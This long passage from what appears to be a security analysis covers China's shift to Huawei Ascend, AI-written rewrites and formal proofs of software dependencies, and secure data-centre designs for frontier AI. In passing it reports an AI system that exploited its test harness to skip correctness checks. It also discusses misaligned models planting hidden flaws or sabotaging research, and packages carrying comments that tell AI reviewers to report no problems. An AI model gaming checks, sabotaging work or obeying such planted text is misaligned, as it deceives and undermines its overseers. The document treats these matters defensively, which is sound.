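Huawei helped train the first three models, so they are weak evidence of how well other companies can use its software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* calls GLM-Image China's first fully domestically trained model, but PanGu-α came almost five years earlier. GLM-Image is also a small image generator. GLM-5 would be much better evidence, but Hugging Face's *GLM-5* notes that Z.ai had not confirmed the Reuters report.

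In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model than the one in the table, from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model on Ascend. If the allegation is true, some of the training behind the model took place on Alibaba's hardware.

The best-documented failure is DeepSeek's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and used Ascend for inference. The reported causes were unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software. Other large companies avoided the problem by renting NVIDIA chips abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that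 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in June 2026 updated all the model's parameters on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to a Shenzhen government post quoted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). This was real progress, but a frontier pre-training run uses many times more chips for weeks or months, so rare faults in the chips and software are much more likely to stop it.

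Unnamed industry sources cited by STAR Market Daily say DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek would use the Ascend 950 and could start training in 2027. Huawei scheduled the training version of that chip for the last quarter of 2026, which fits this timing.

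### Years, people and money

PanGu-α came less than two years after Huawei's first training chip, and CANN's first open-source version came about six years after the chip. If V5 goes ahead on time, DeepSeek will first rely on Ascend to pre-train a main model eight years after that chip. A state that began a similar effort only when its AI project became worth attacking would probably finish too late.

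Huawei has not published how many engineers work on Ascend's software. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that customers found CANN unstable and hard to use, and that Huawei had sent engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help them move their code from CUDA. For a rough comparison, Huawei said that replacing the American system it used to manage its business took three years and thousands of people, a job it completed in 2023. That system had far less demanding performance requirements than an AI training stack.

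Huawei plans to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) a year for five years on developing its ecosystem and open-source computing, according to IEEE ComSoc. That is about $10.5 billion in total. Huawei has also promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year, according to its *Ascend* (2025). Five of its 384-chip machines provide that much computing power. The five-year budget is a poor guide to what replacing NVIDIA's software has cost, because it covers more than Ascend and leaves out Huawei's earlier spending and the cost to customers of rewriting their code.

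By late 2026 Ascend was a serious alternative for inference. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its matrix library DeepGEMM and several other tools, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Ascend for its own customers, as *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports.

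Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis call Huawei's ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their judgement is easier to accept for inference than for pre-training, because no leading lab outside Huawei's partnerships has publicly confirmed pre-training a model on that ecosystem. Huawei's chips still trail NVIDIA's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

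Xu said in the autumn of 2026 that Ascend had overtaken NVIDIA in China. He relied on Huawei's own data and admitted that NVIDIA's share was hard to measure, according to *95%到8%* (司库财经, 2026). Even if he is right, export controls and Beijing's restrictions had removed much of the competition, so the sales are weak evidence of which software customers would have chosen.

### What still comes from shared code

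An Ascend server still runs Linux, hundreds of Python packages and usually PyTorch. Switching to Ascend would therefore hardly reduce the 15 million lines of open-source code that a training server might use by the earlier estimate. Ascend's software mainly replaces NVIDIA's closed code, which that estimate left out.

Huawei's replacements also contain shared code. BiSheng's final stage builds on LLVM, according to LLVM's *HIVM* (2026). Huawei's *Build and Installation* shows that AscendNPU-IR also uses LLVM's source, with Huawei's patches applied first. Huawei's engineers have to keep adapting those patches as LLVM changes. A backdoor in LLVM could reach both Triton on NVIDIA's chips and Triton-Ascend on Huawei's. Huawei's communication library includes code copyrighted by Meta, according to its *Third Party Open Source Software Notice*.

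A poisoned Python package could steal passwords from a server with Ascend chips just as it could from one with NVIDIA chips. Many Chinese developers install packages from mirrors at Chinese universities, but these mirrors copy PyPI automatically, so they would also copy a malicious release.

### A friendlier vendor with younger code

China gains security mainly because an Ascend cluster does not depend on a company under American law. Washington cannot order Huawei to put a location check in its firmware or withhold a security fix. Beijing also has the same power over Huawei that Washington has over NVIDIA. Beijing could demand the source code for BiSheng and the firmware and have its own engineers rebuild both, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

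A company such as DeepSeek gains less, because it still depends on a vendor's closed compiler and firmware. A rival can also get in through a loyal vendor. In 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described how the NSA had broken into Huawei's headquarters network and obtained source code for some of its products. An attack on CANN would also put few American systems at risk.

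New code also brings accidental flaws. Britain's inspectors found many in Huawei's telephone equipment. Huawei has since spent heavily on improving its software development methods, so Ascend's software may be better. But outsiders have been able to read most of CANN's code for only about a year, and far fewer people use it than use CUDA.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old software stack and its replacement each started with 1,000 serious flaws, and that years of use and outside research have reduced the old one's to 300. Switching would then add 700 flaws. An AI audit that found 86% of the flaws in each, the share found in DARPA's final, would leave 42 in the old stack and 140 in the new one. The difference would fall to 98, though the new stack would still have more than three times as many. NVIDIA also has an advantage in AI auditing, because it can use Anthropic's models through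 Project Glasswing, while Anthropic does not sell to Chinese-owned companies.

Switching from NVIDIA's software to Ascend's is probably worthwhile for China if its main fear is an order from Washington to NVIDIA. Ascend is probably less secure for now against hackers who don't need a vendor's help, though its open libraries make this easier to fix.

Because China has both NVIDIA and Ascend chips, it can also check one against the other. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei checked the numerical accuracy of single operators and whole training runs, so that results would agree across different hardware. They were looking for ordinary errors, but if engineers repeated a sample of training steps on both kinds of chip, a large disagreement could also expose tampering in either vendor's libraries. The comparison would miss tampering in shared code such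 as PyTorch, and errors small enough to pass for rounding.

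## Rewriting and proving dependencies with AI

Huawei's engineers spent years writing substitutes for NVIDIA's libraries. In February 2026 a team of AI agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks, and by October AI was writing mathematical proofs that some programs cannot crash. A national project could use AI both to rewrite code it does not trust and to prove things about the replacement. Checking that new code does the right thing still takes a lot of work, even though writing it now takes little.

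### A C compiler for $20,000

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust. They worked without internet access, and their nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines, so each line cost about 20 cents. Reading it would cost more than writing it did. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer on the $400,000 salary assumed earlier would need 500 hours, which would cost about $133,000.

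The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, and large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Its code for one early stage of starting Linux on Intel-type processors was too large, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. It produced less efficient code with every optimisation on than GCC did with every optimisation off.

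Carlini tried hard to fix these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something that had worked. After the release, users found that on some machines the compiler failed on "Hello, world", the first program in most textbooks, because it could not find the standard header files. Newer models should do better.

The agents also relied on GCC to find their mistakes. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and had the new compiler handle only a random few. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had made a mistake in those few files, so each agent could hunt for a different bug. This method works only if a good original exists to compare against.

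The new compiler would be a weak choice as the trusted compiler in Wheeler's backdoor test. Building it requires the standard Rust compiler, which uses LLVM, and it cannot compile C++, so it cannot build current versions of GCC.

### Other rewrites, and what their tests missed

DARPA launched the TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme in 2024. Memory misuse is the most common cause of serious flaws in C programs, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause it. Earlier automatic translators relied heavily on Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of the compiler's checks. TRACTOR aims to produce the kind of code a skilled Rust programmer would write.

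Individual developers have started rewriting code with AI without waiting for DARPA. In early 2026 Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, used AI to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He directed the work closely and required the old and new versions to give identical output. In about two weeks he had about 25,000 lines of Rust, which passed every test that the old version passed.

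The same month, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used AI to reimplement most of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, in a week for about $1,100. Within days Vercel, which develops Next.js, reported seven security flaws in the new version, two of them critical. Vercel had a commercial reason to look for them, but the flaws were real. Ordinary tests can miss such flaws because they mostly check that a program does what honest users want, rather than whether it blocks attackers.

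AI is well suited to rewriting GPU programs, called kernels, because each has one job and anyone can measure its speed. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which AI models propose changes to code and test them, sped up a matrix routine used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. But in February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, and outside engineers could not reproduce some of the gains. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program that let kernels avoid the correctness check.

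### How to rewrite a library

Engineers replacing a library first decide which behaviour to keep. They record which functions their own code calls and with what inputs, then collect the documentation, tests and examples of correct output. They can leave out any behaviour their code does not use, which may be most of the library.

AI agents then write the new version, preferably without seeing the old source code. Unlike an audit, this can remove a backdoor that nobody has found. For example, if the old library corrupts gradients only when it detects a secret pattern, agents translating the source line by line might copy that behaviour, but agents working from the documentation and tests would have no reason to reproduce it.

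Next, a test program feeds the same inputs to both versions and compares the results. Runtime Verification, a company that sells proofs of software, did this after rewriting some of Linux's C code in Rust. After it fixed one mismatch, the two versions gave the same results in all 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the possible paths from one piece of the code to the next.

Runtime Verification also found a defect in how the C code calculated the size of an image buffer. The product of the image's width, height and bits per pixel could be too large for a 32-bit variable and wrap around to a wrong value. Linux's build settings define the result of this wraparound, but the company had compiled the old code without the necessary setting, so the compiler optimised it differently. The behaviour a rewrite must preserve therefore depends on the old library's build settings as well as its source.

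When the versions disagree, the agents repair the new one and run the tests again. If *n* random runs show no disagreement, engineers can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs generated the same way, or about one in 18,000 for 54,019 runs. This testing gives no protection against a trigger that random inputs would never hit.

The tests therefore limit how good the rewrite can be. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Some mistakes also cause no visible failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that automated tools rarely detect logic bugs, in which a program breaks unstated rules about how it should work. The simplest of four methods for finding these bugs with language models worked best.

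Once the new version passes, engineers measure its speed in a real training run, since a slow replacement wastes time on expensive GPUs. After they install the replacement, the project has to maintain it.

### What a proof needs

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that code meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what the code must do. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs tried.

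A compression library has a simple example. If *C* compresses data and *D* decompresses it, then for any data *d*,

*D*(*C*(*d*)) = *d*.

Lean (2026), from the developers of the Lean programming language, which also checks proofs, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the widely used library zlib from C to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved a theorem about it.

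The theorem alone is not enough, because it would also hold for a pair of programs that left the data unchanged or used a format no other program could read. The specification also has to describe the compressed format. In the Lean version, the tests check some of what the theorem leaves out.

Later, more than 105 million automated test runs found no memory flaws in the proved code. They did find a bug in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run, and another in a file parser that the proofs did not cover. Either bug could affect a user of the library.

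Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved its C code correct in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse. At 20 person-years per 8,700 lines, the 15 million lines that a training server might use would take about 34,000 person-years.

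Proving the C compiler CompCert correct took a lot of work but gave real protection against bugs. The proof, which shows that the compiler's translation preserves the meaning of the source code, took about three person-years according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs in GCC, LLVM and others. They also found bugs in unproved parts of CompCert, but six years of processor time turned up no wrong translation in the proved part.

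### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much AI had lowered the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with random inputs. Developers write small programs for this service, each of which passes data to part of a library. Claude proved the following statement for 239 of these programs:

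for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally.

Claude's proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the checks that developers wrote into the code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Testing could not cover all the possible inputs, because a 64-megabyte file has 512 million bits. The proof-checking program Rocq accepted the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

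The proofs came to about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change a library to finish the proof, the proof applies only to the changed version.

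The guarantee also covers only the parts of each library that the test programs reach. It assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a program with its libraries built in, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers have x86 or Arm processors, share libraries between programs and run many threads. The proofs also don't cover faulty hardware.

The choice of processor is probably a temporary limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux program on an x86 processor. Proofs about finished machine code have a big advantage over proofs about source code, because the code they examine includes any backdoor the compiler added.

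But a library with a backdoor that copied a password or slightly changed a gradient would still satisfy Claude's statement as long as it did not crash. Proofs against sabotage need a specification of the correct output. Anthropic's project included two such proofs. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's copy of zlib follows the published standard for the compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language.

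Python's main interpreter, CPython, has no official formal specification, so Anthropic also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The interpreters agreed on 99.95% of the programs, leaving about 850 disagreements. According to OpenNET, these were all known edge cases.

### Proofs for AI infrastructure

RAND consulted 23 experts for a study of verified machine-learning infrastructure, which it published in June 2026. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the study's question as whether mathematical proof could do much to protect the systems that AI runs on.

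RAND also funded a practical test. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, with the company Math, Inc., to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, the part of Linux that sets up encrypted connections between machines. The goal is to prove that the code follows its protocol and never misuses memory. At seL4's rate, the proof would take almost three person-years. WireGuard is an unusually good target because its protocol is short and has a precise published description.

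Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, is closer to AI. It targets software that runs trained models for many users, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). It aims to prevent attacks that shut the service down and to keep users on the same GPU from affecting one another. The British research agency ARIA funds it. A national project would also need proofs for training software, mainly to show that it computes gradients correctly.

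After rewriting a piece of code, a project would ideally prove that the old and new versions behave identically. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists tools for this among its suggested research projects, so a national AI project cannot yet count on having them. Such a tool could also expose a backdoor in the original code, because the proof must fail if the two versions differ on any input, and investigators could then examine what the original does with that input.

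### A weights file and a gradient sum

Both methods are much harder for some parts of a training stack than for others. Many projects store model weights in safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face. Each file contains the length of a header, the header itself and a block of data, in that order. For each table of numbers, the header gives the type, the dimensions and where the table starts and ends in the data block.

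The rules fit in a few lines. If a table has dimensions *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, each number takes *w* bytes, and the table runs from position *a* to position *b* of a data block *L* bytes long, then

0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *L* and *b* − *a* = *w* × *s*₁ × … × *s*ₖ.

The tables must also fill the block without gaps or overlaps. A correct parser returns exactly the right bytes for every file that follows the rules and rejects every other file.

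AI agents could write this parser from the format's description and test it against the original on thousands of real and damaged files. Proving the parser correct is also realistic, and the proof would force the agents to handle the kind of overflow that Runtime Verification found, because the specification multiplies whole numbers of any size while the program multiplies 64-bit ones. The format rarely changes, so the parser would need little maintenance.

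The task of NCCL, NVIDIA's open-source communication library, sounds just as simple. Each of *N* GPUs starts with a list of gradients, and each should end with the sum of all the lists. If arithmetic were exact, this would completely specify the result.

GPUs round every addition, so the specification needs an agreed tolerance. In the common 32-bit format, one addition can be wrong by a fraction *u* of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the GPUs add *N* numbers one after another, the total can be wrong by up to about (*N* − 1)*u* times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. If they add the numbers in pairs, then add the pairs' totals, and so on, the error is at most about *u* log₂ *N* times the same sum.

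When results from 1,024 GPUs are added together, the limit on rounding error is about 6 parts in 100,000 if they are added one by one and 6 parts in 10 million if they are added in pairs. A test that accepts both methods must use the looser limit, which lets a saboteur hide errors about a hundred times as large as the stricter limit would allow. Fixing the order of the additions, as the RepOps library does, removes the need for a tolerance.

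Much of the difficulty in rewriting NCCL comes from coordinating communication between GPUs rather than from the arithmetic. NCCL has to choose a method that suits the message size and the wiring between the servers, handle broken links, and never leave two GPUs waiting for each other. Some bugs appear only on thousands of GPUs, so testing a replacement takes machines away from training. A proof could show that the plan for exchanging messages counts every gradient once and never gets stuck. Extending the proof to the running code would require an accurate model of GPU memory, network cards and NVIDIA's closed driver, and outsiders can't easily write such a model.

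The same comparison for other parts of the stack, with rough judgements about late 2026, looks like this:

| Dependency | Rewriting with AI | Proving | Keeping current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-file parser | Easy | Realistic for the whole parser | Easy; the format is stable |
| Compression library | Done, in Lean | Done for important properties | Easy |
| C compiler | Done, but its programs ran slowly | Done by people for CompCert | Moderate |
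| Matrix routines | Practical for the few shapes a run uses | Hard without a model of the GPU | New work for each type of chip |
| NCCL | Possible for one cluster's layout | The message plan, but not yet the whole system | Hard |
| Linux kernel | Practical only in parts | Small parts | Very hard; it changes daily |
| GPU firmware | Useless without NVIDIA's signature | Only with NVIDIA's help | NVIDIA decides |

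At Carlini's 20 cents a line, rewriting all 15 million lines of code that a server might use would cost $3 million. This is a poor estimate because it leaves out the cost of testing, review and finding bugs that appear only in use. A project would do better to start with small libraries that read untrusted files, where a specification exists and a mistake is dangerous.

The project can also prove code that others have already rewritten. Linux now has more than 90,000 lines of Rust, about 0.2% of the kernel. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a first proof about some of this code that required no changes to it, though with caveats. The project could keep using the upstream version, but would have to check the proof again after each update.

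### The case against replacing old code

Like Huawei's replacements for NVIDIA's software, an AI rewrite starts without the old code's years of fixes. The seven flaws in Cloudflare's version of Next.js illustrate the risk. A memory-safe language and a proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, but the risk remains for any part that has neither. For that part, auditing the existing code with AI is probably better than rewriting it.

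A specification can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* covers a more basic problem, that most software has no specification at all. AI can also help write specifications. According to ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8% of the short programming problems in one test, though the test's own stricter scoring accepted only 81.3%. PyTorch would be far harder to specify than these problems.

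In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but is not much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean very different things. A buyer should therefore ask exactly what theorem was proved and what it assumes.

After rewriting a dependency, the project can no longer apply upstream fixes directly. Only some of these fixes will repair flaws that the new code shares, but AI agents can read each one and identify those. The project also loses the outsiders who would have found flaws in the new code. These problems matter less for a small parser with a complete proof than for a private version of PyTorch, which would also soon lack features that researchers want.

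Rewriting is more limited when the hardware is closed. In early 2026 the programmer Vladimir Varankin had AI agents write a FreeBSD driver for the Wi-Fi chip in his old MacBook, using the open Linux driver as a guide. The chip still needed its maker's firmware. Agents could probably extend the open drivers for NVIDIA's GPUs in the same way, or write a substitute for ptxas and compare its results with the original's, but the GPUs would still need NVIDIA's signed firmware.

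The model that writes the code also becomes part of the trusted computing base. It might add flaws because a rival has tampered with it or because it is misaligned. If such a model wrote the training software for its successor, it could pass on a hidden flaw, much as Thompson's compiler did. Carlini, a former penetration tester, is uneasy about programmers deploying code they have never checked.

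Proofs are the best protection against errors or sabotage by an AI that rewrites dependencies. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is small enough for people to examine. Lean has several checkers that different programmers wrote independently, and a dishonest model would have to fool all of them to get an invalid proof accepted.

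The AI could more easily write a specification that sounded right but left room for a backdoor, so people would have to read the specification themselves. Reading the one for the weights-file parser would take an afternoon.

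## Facilities designed to trust less software

Reviewing a dependency, rewriting it or proving it correct takes work for each piece of code. Another approach is to design the data centre so that most of its code could be malicious without doing much harm. Two designs from 2026 attempt this: a draft security standard for companies that train frontier models, and a plan for a sealed centre that only runs finished models.

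### A thousand experts and a billion dollars

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. The group wants American AI companies to have the option of reaching Security Level 5. The standard has no official force, though NIST (2026) put a talk about it on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data centres.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access its state has built up over decades. The xz backdoor took about two and a half years and needed one visible contributor, with a few fake personas in support. If such an operation takes five people (a made-up figure for illustration), this attacker could run 200 of them at once against a stack with several hundred packages.

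Security Level 5 originally concerned only theft. RAND (2024), which defined the five levels, did not cover the integrity or availability of models. Thiergart and colleagues include both, so their standard is also meant to prevent sabotage, but most of its detailed requirements still deal with protecting secrets. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, a stage similar to the threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja expect to provoke an attack.

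### Enclaves inside an air gap

Under the draft, a company develops its models on a network with no connection to any outside network, an arrangement called an *air gap*. The network may cover several sites, and traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one maker's firmware would not expose the traffic.

*Weight Enclaves* inside this network contain the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including training systems. An enclave has as little software as possible and runs only code that the company has tested, approved and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

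If the weights took up two terabytes and outgoing traffic were limited to one megabit per second (both figures are invented), a thief using the whole link would need about 185 days to get the weights out, whichever package contained the malicious code. The draft does not set the limit, and by its own account the method fails unless the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

Outside the enclaves, code can run without full human review if it is confined and has few privileges. This looser rule is mainly meant to let AI models write and run their own experiments.

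The limit on outgoing data removes nearly all the software in an enclave from the trusted computing base for keeping the weights secret, but getting correct results still depends on a large trusted computing base.

| Goal | What has to work correctly | How much the enclave helps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights inside | The device that limits outgoing data, and checks on people and disks leaving | A great deal |
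| Get correct results | Everything that can alter the calculation, from PyTorch to GPU firmware | Somewhat, because there is less software |
| Keep training running | Everything that can crash or damage a server | Somewhat, for the same reason |

### Shutting the server out of the chip

The draft also aims to reduce the need to trust the server around each AI chip. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the server could access them. The chip would also block the server's main processor from reading its memory. A compromised Linux kernel or management controller could then no longer read the weights.

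A compromised server might still run approved GPU programs in a harmful order. One remedy in the draft is to have the chip's firmware check that operations follow an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's chips, showed how to do this without trusting the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues want the check in order to prevent leaks, but it would probably also stop a malicious server from skipping or repeating training steps.

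Such a design makes the chip's firmware more important, and the draft requires chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. A project that met the requirement with NVIDIA's chips would depend less on Linux and more on NVIDIA.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether chips with these features will be available in time.

### Rules for suppliers

The draft adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. One control in the catalogue calls for organisations to assess every component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it, and suggests methods such as code analysis and fuzzing. A project that applied this to every Python package would need something like a private mirror with its own reviewers. The draft's own guidance on this control only calls for testing a sample of AI chips, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware.

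Another control calls for several sources of critical components where feasible. The draft sets a specific requirement only for the encryption devices between sites. For other components, it allows alternative safeguards if the market offers too little choice, as with PyTorch and the Linux kernel.

Where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, the draft calls for custom development. The organisation should keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain the component itself. The draft does not name any components that need to be custom-built. A small parser that AI can rewrite would be an easy choice, but a project cannot replace the most worrying components, such as GPU firmware.

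Some rules suit companies better than open-source projects. Contractors must impose the same security terms on their subcontractors, and the draft extends the checks to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. A server maker could pass such terms on to AMI, but the volunteer who maintained xz Utils had no contract with anyone who used it. The required supplier inventory could also miss him, because it only has to list direct suppliers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres, which could fill some gaps in companies' own lists.

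The thin treatment of software is partly deliberate. This first version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and later versions are supposed to add most of the other controls. But the appendix has only two open questions about supply chains, and both concern data rather than third-party code. One is how to test the tools that detect malicious data, and the other is how to track screening when a project starts using a new type of data.

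The draft tells organisations to hold all outside data, including code, in a physically separate area until it passes automatic screening, and to have people review some or all of what the screening flags. It also warns that attackers may design code to mislead the AI models that review it. For instance, a package could contain a comment telling the model to report no problems. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

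### RAND's centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses an easier problem, because inference data centres run models but do not train them. Its design splits the system into isolated parts, connects them with *data diodes*, and uses formally verified rules for communication between the parts.

A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical one, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may have to send everything more than once.

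An inference centre has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs a path in each direction. Malicious code could enter with the questions or an update and hide stolen data in the answers. A diode does not check the content of messages, so other components must do so, which makes them part of the trusted computing base. They need to be small enough for people to verify.

RAND wants designers to start from the centre's purpose and work down to the circuits, including only the features that purpose requires. An ordinary AI server has up to 30 components with updatable firmware, much of it for features a sealed centre would never use. A centre built with commercial GPUs would still run the manufacturer's signed firmware, but the diodes would limit where that firmware could send data.

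In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a similar idea, a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, eighth in importance among possible security projects, just ahead of formal verification. RAND had suggested in 2024 that such hardware could let people use a model without being able to copy it, as some modules already do with cryptographic keys.

The 2026 report says proven technologies are enough to build these centres today. But it also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so the claim is better supported for the individual technologies than for a complete centre. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

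### Fixed software and daily changes

Software that does not change makes the other defences much more practical. Reviewers can finish reading it, every server can run the same approved version for months, and engineers can check its answers by recomputing them on other machines. Cankaya's proposal for verifying AI agreements combines such recomputation with control over the information entering and leaving a group of chips, so that rival states do not have to trust each other's chips.

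Training and research need new code every day. If engineers make 200 changes a day to code that runs in the enclaves, and each takes half an hour to review, the project needs about 17 reviewers who each read for six hours a day. Delays may be a bigger problem than reviewers' salaries. If an engineer needs ten attempts to get something working and each waits half a day for approval, the waiting alone takes a full working week. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the draft allows unreviewed code outside the enclaves.

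That freedom leaves open another route for sabotage. Researchers use experiments in the wider network to decide how to build the next model. A malicious library there could make a good training method look bad, and the researchers would then write sound code for a worse method. The code would pass every review and get a valid signature before it entered the enclave.

An AI model that writes the experiments could do the same thing. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that misaligned models might sabotage research, but this version of the standard has no measures aimed specifically at them.

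### Harm that never leaves the building

An air gap would have reduced the damage from most of the malicious code found in recent years, because that code needed to communicate with its authors. An air gap offers less protection against code that can operate without outside communication.

| Malicious code inside the network | What the air gap prevents | What the code could still do |
|---|---|---|
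| A password stealer, as in LiteLLM | Sending the passwords out | Use them to spread to other machines inside |
| A login backdoor, as in xz Utils | Connections from outside | Little, unless someone inside has the key |
| Malware in a management controller | Commands from outside | Damage motherboards on a chosen date |
| Altered calculations, as in fast16 | Reports on whether the attack is working | Keep corrupting results |

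Cutting off those reports helps even against sabotage. Against a sealed network, the makers of fast16 would have had to guess which software versions their victims ran, and a wrong guess might have caused a crash that revealed the attack. Saboteurs could still learn something from the quality of the models a project releases, and could send new instructions through later software updates.

Covert sabotage might do the most damage. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, warns that it might at first only degrade performance gradually and waste resources. She argues that a project hit just as AI research becomes automated might never catch up. Limits on outgoing data can't prevent such sabotage, so the project still needs independent checks of its results.

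To recover from code that halts work or destroys hardware, a project needs offline copies of its weights, spare servers, and ideally a second cluster with different chips and firmware. An air gap can slow recovery because outside technicians need escorts and replacement software must pass screening.

### The cost of secrecy and six months' notice

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what their standard would cost. In her talk, Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information in American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, separate supply chains and limits on remote work and travel.

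The draft could also restrict how companies train models. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect over a network, so transfers above the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible, but suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of gradients a day. The disks could also carry malware into the enclaves, as USB sticks did at Natanz.

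The Task Force aims to have everything ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In 2024 RAND thought that developing and installing the critical measures might take five years, or until about 2029. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so a company might need SL5 before it is available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that without extra effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI research is automated. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem.

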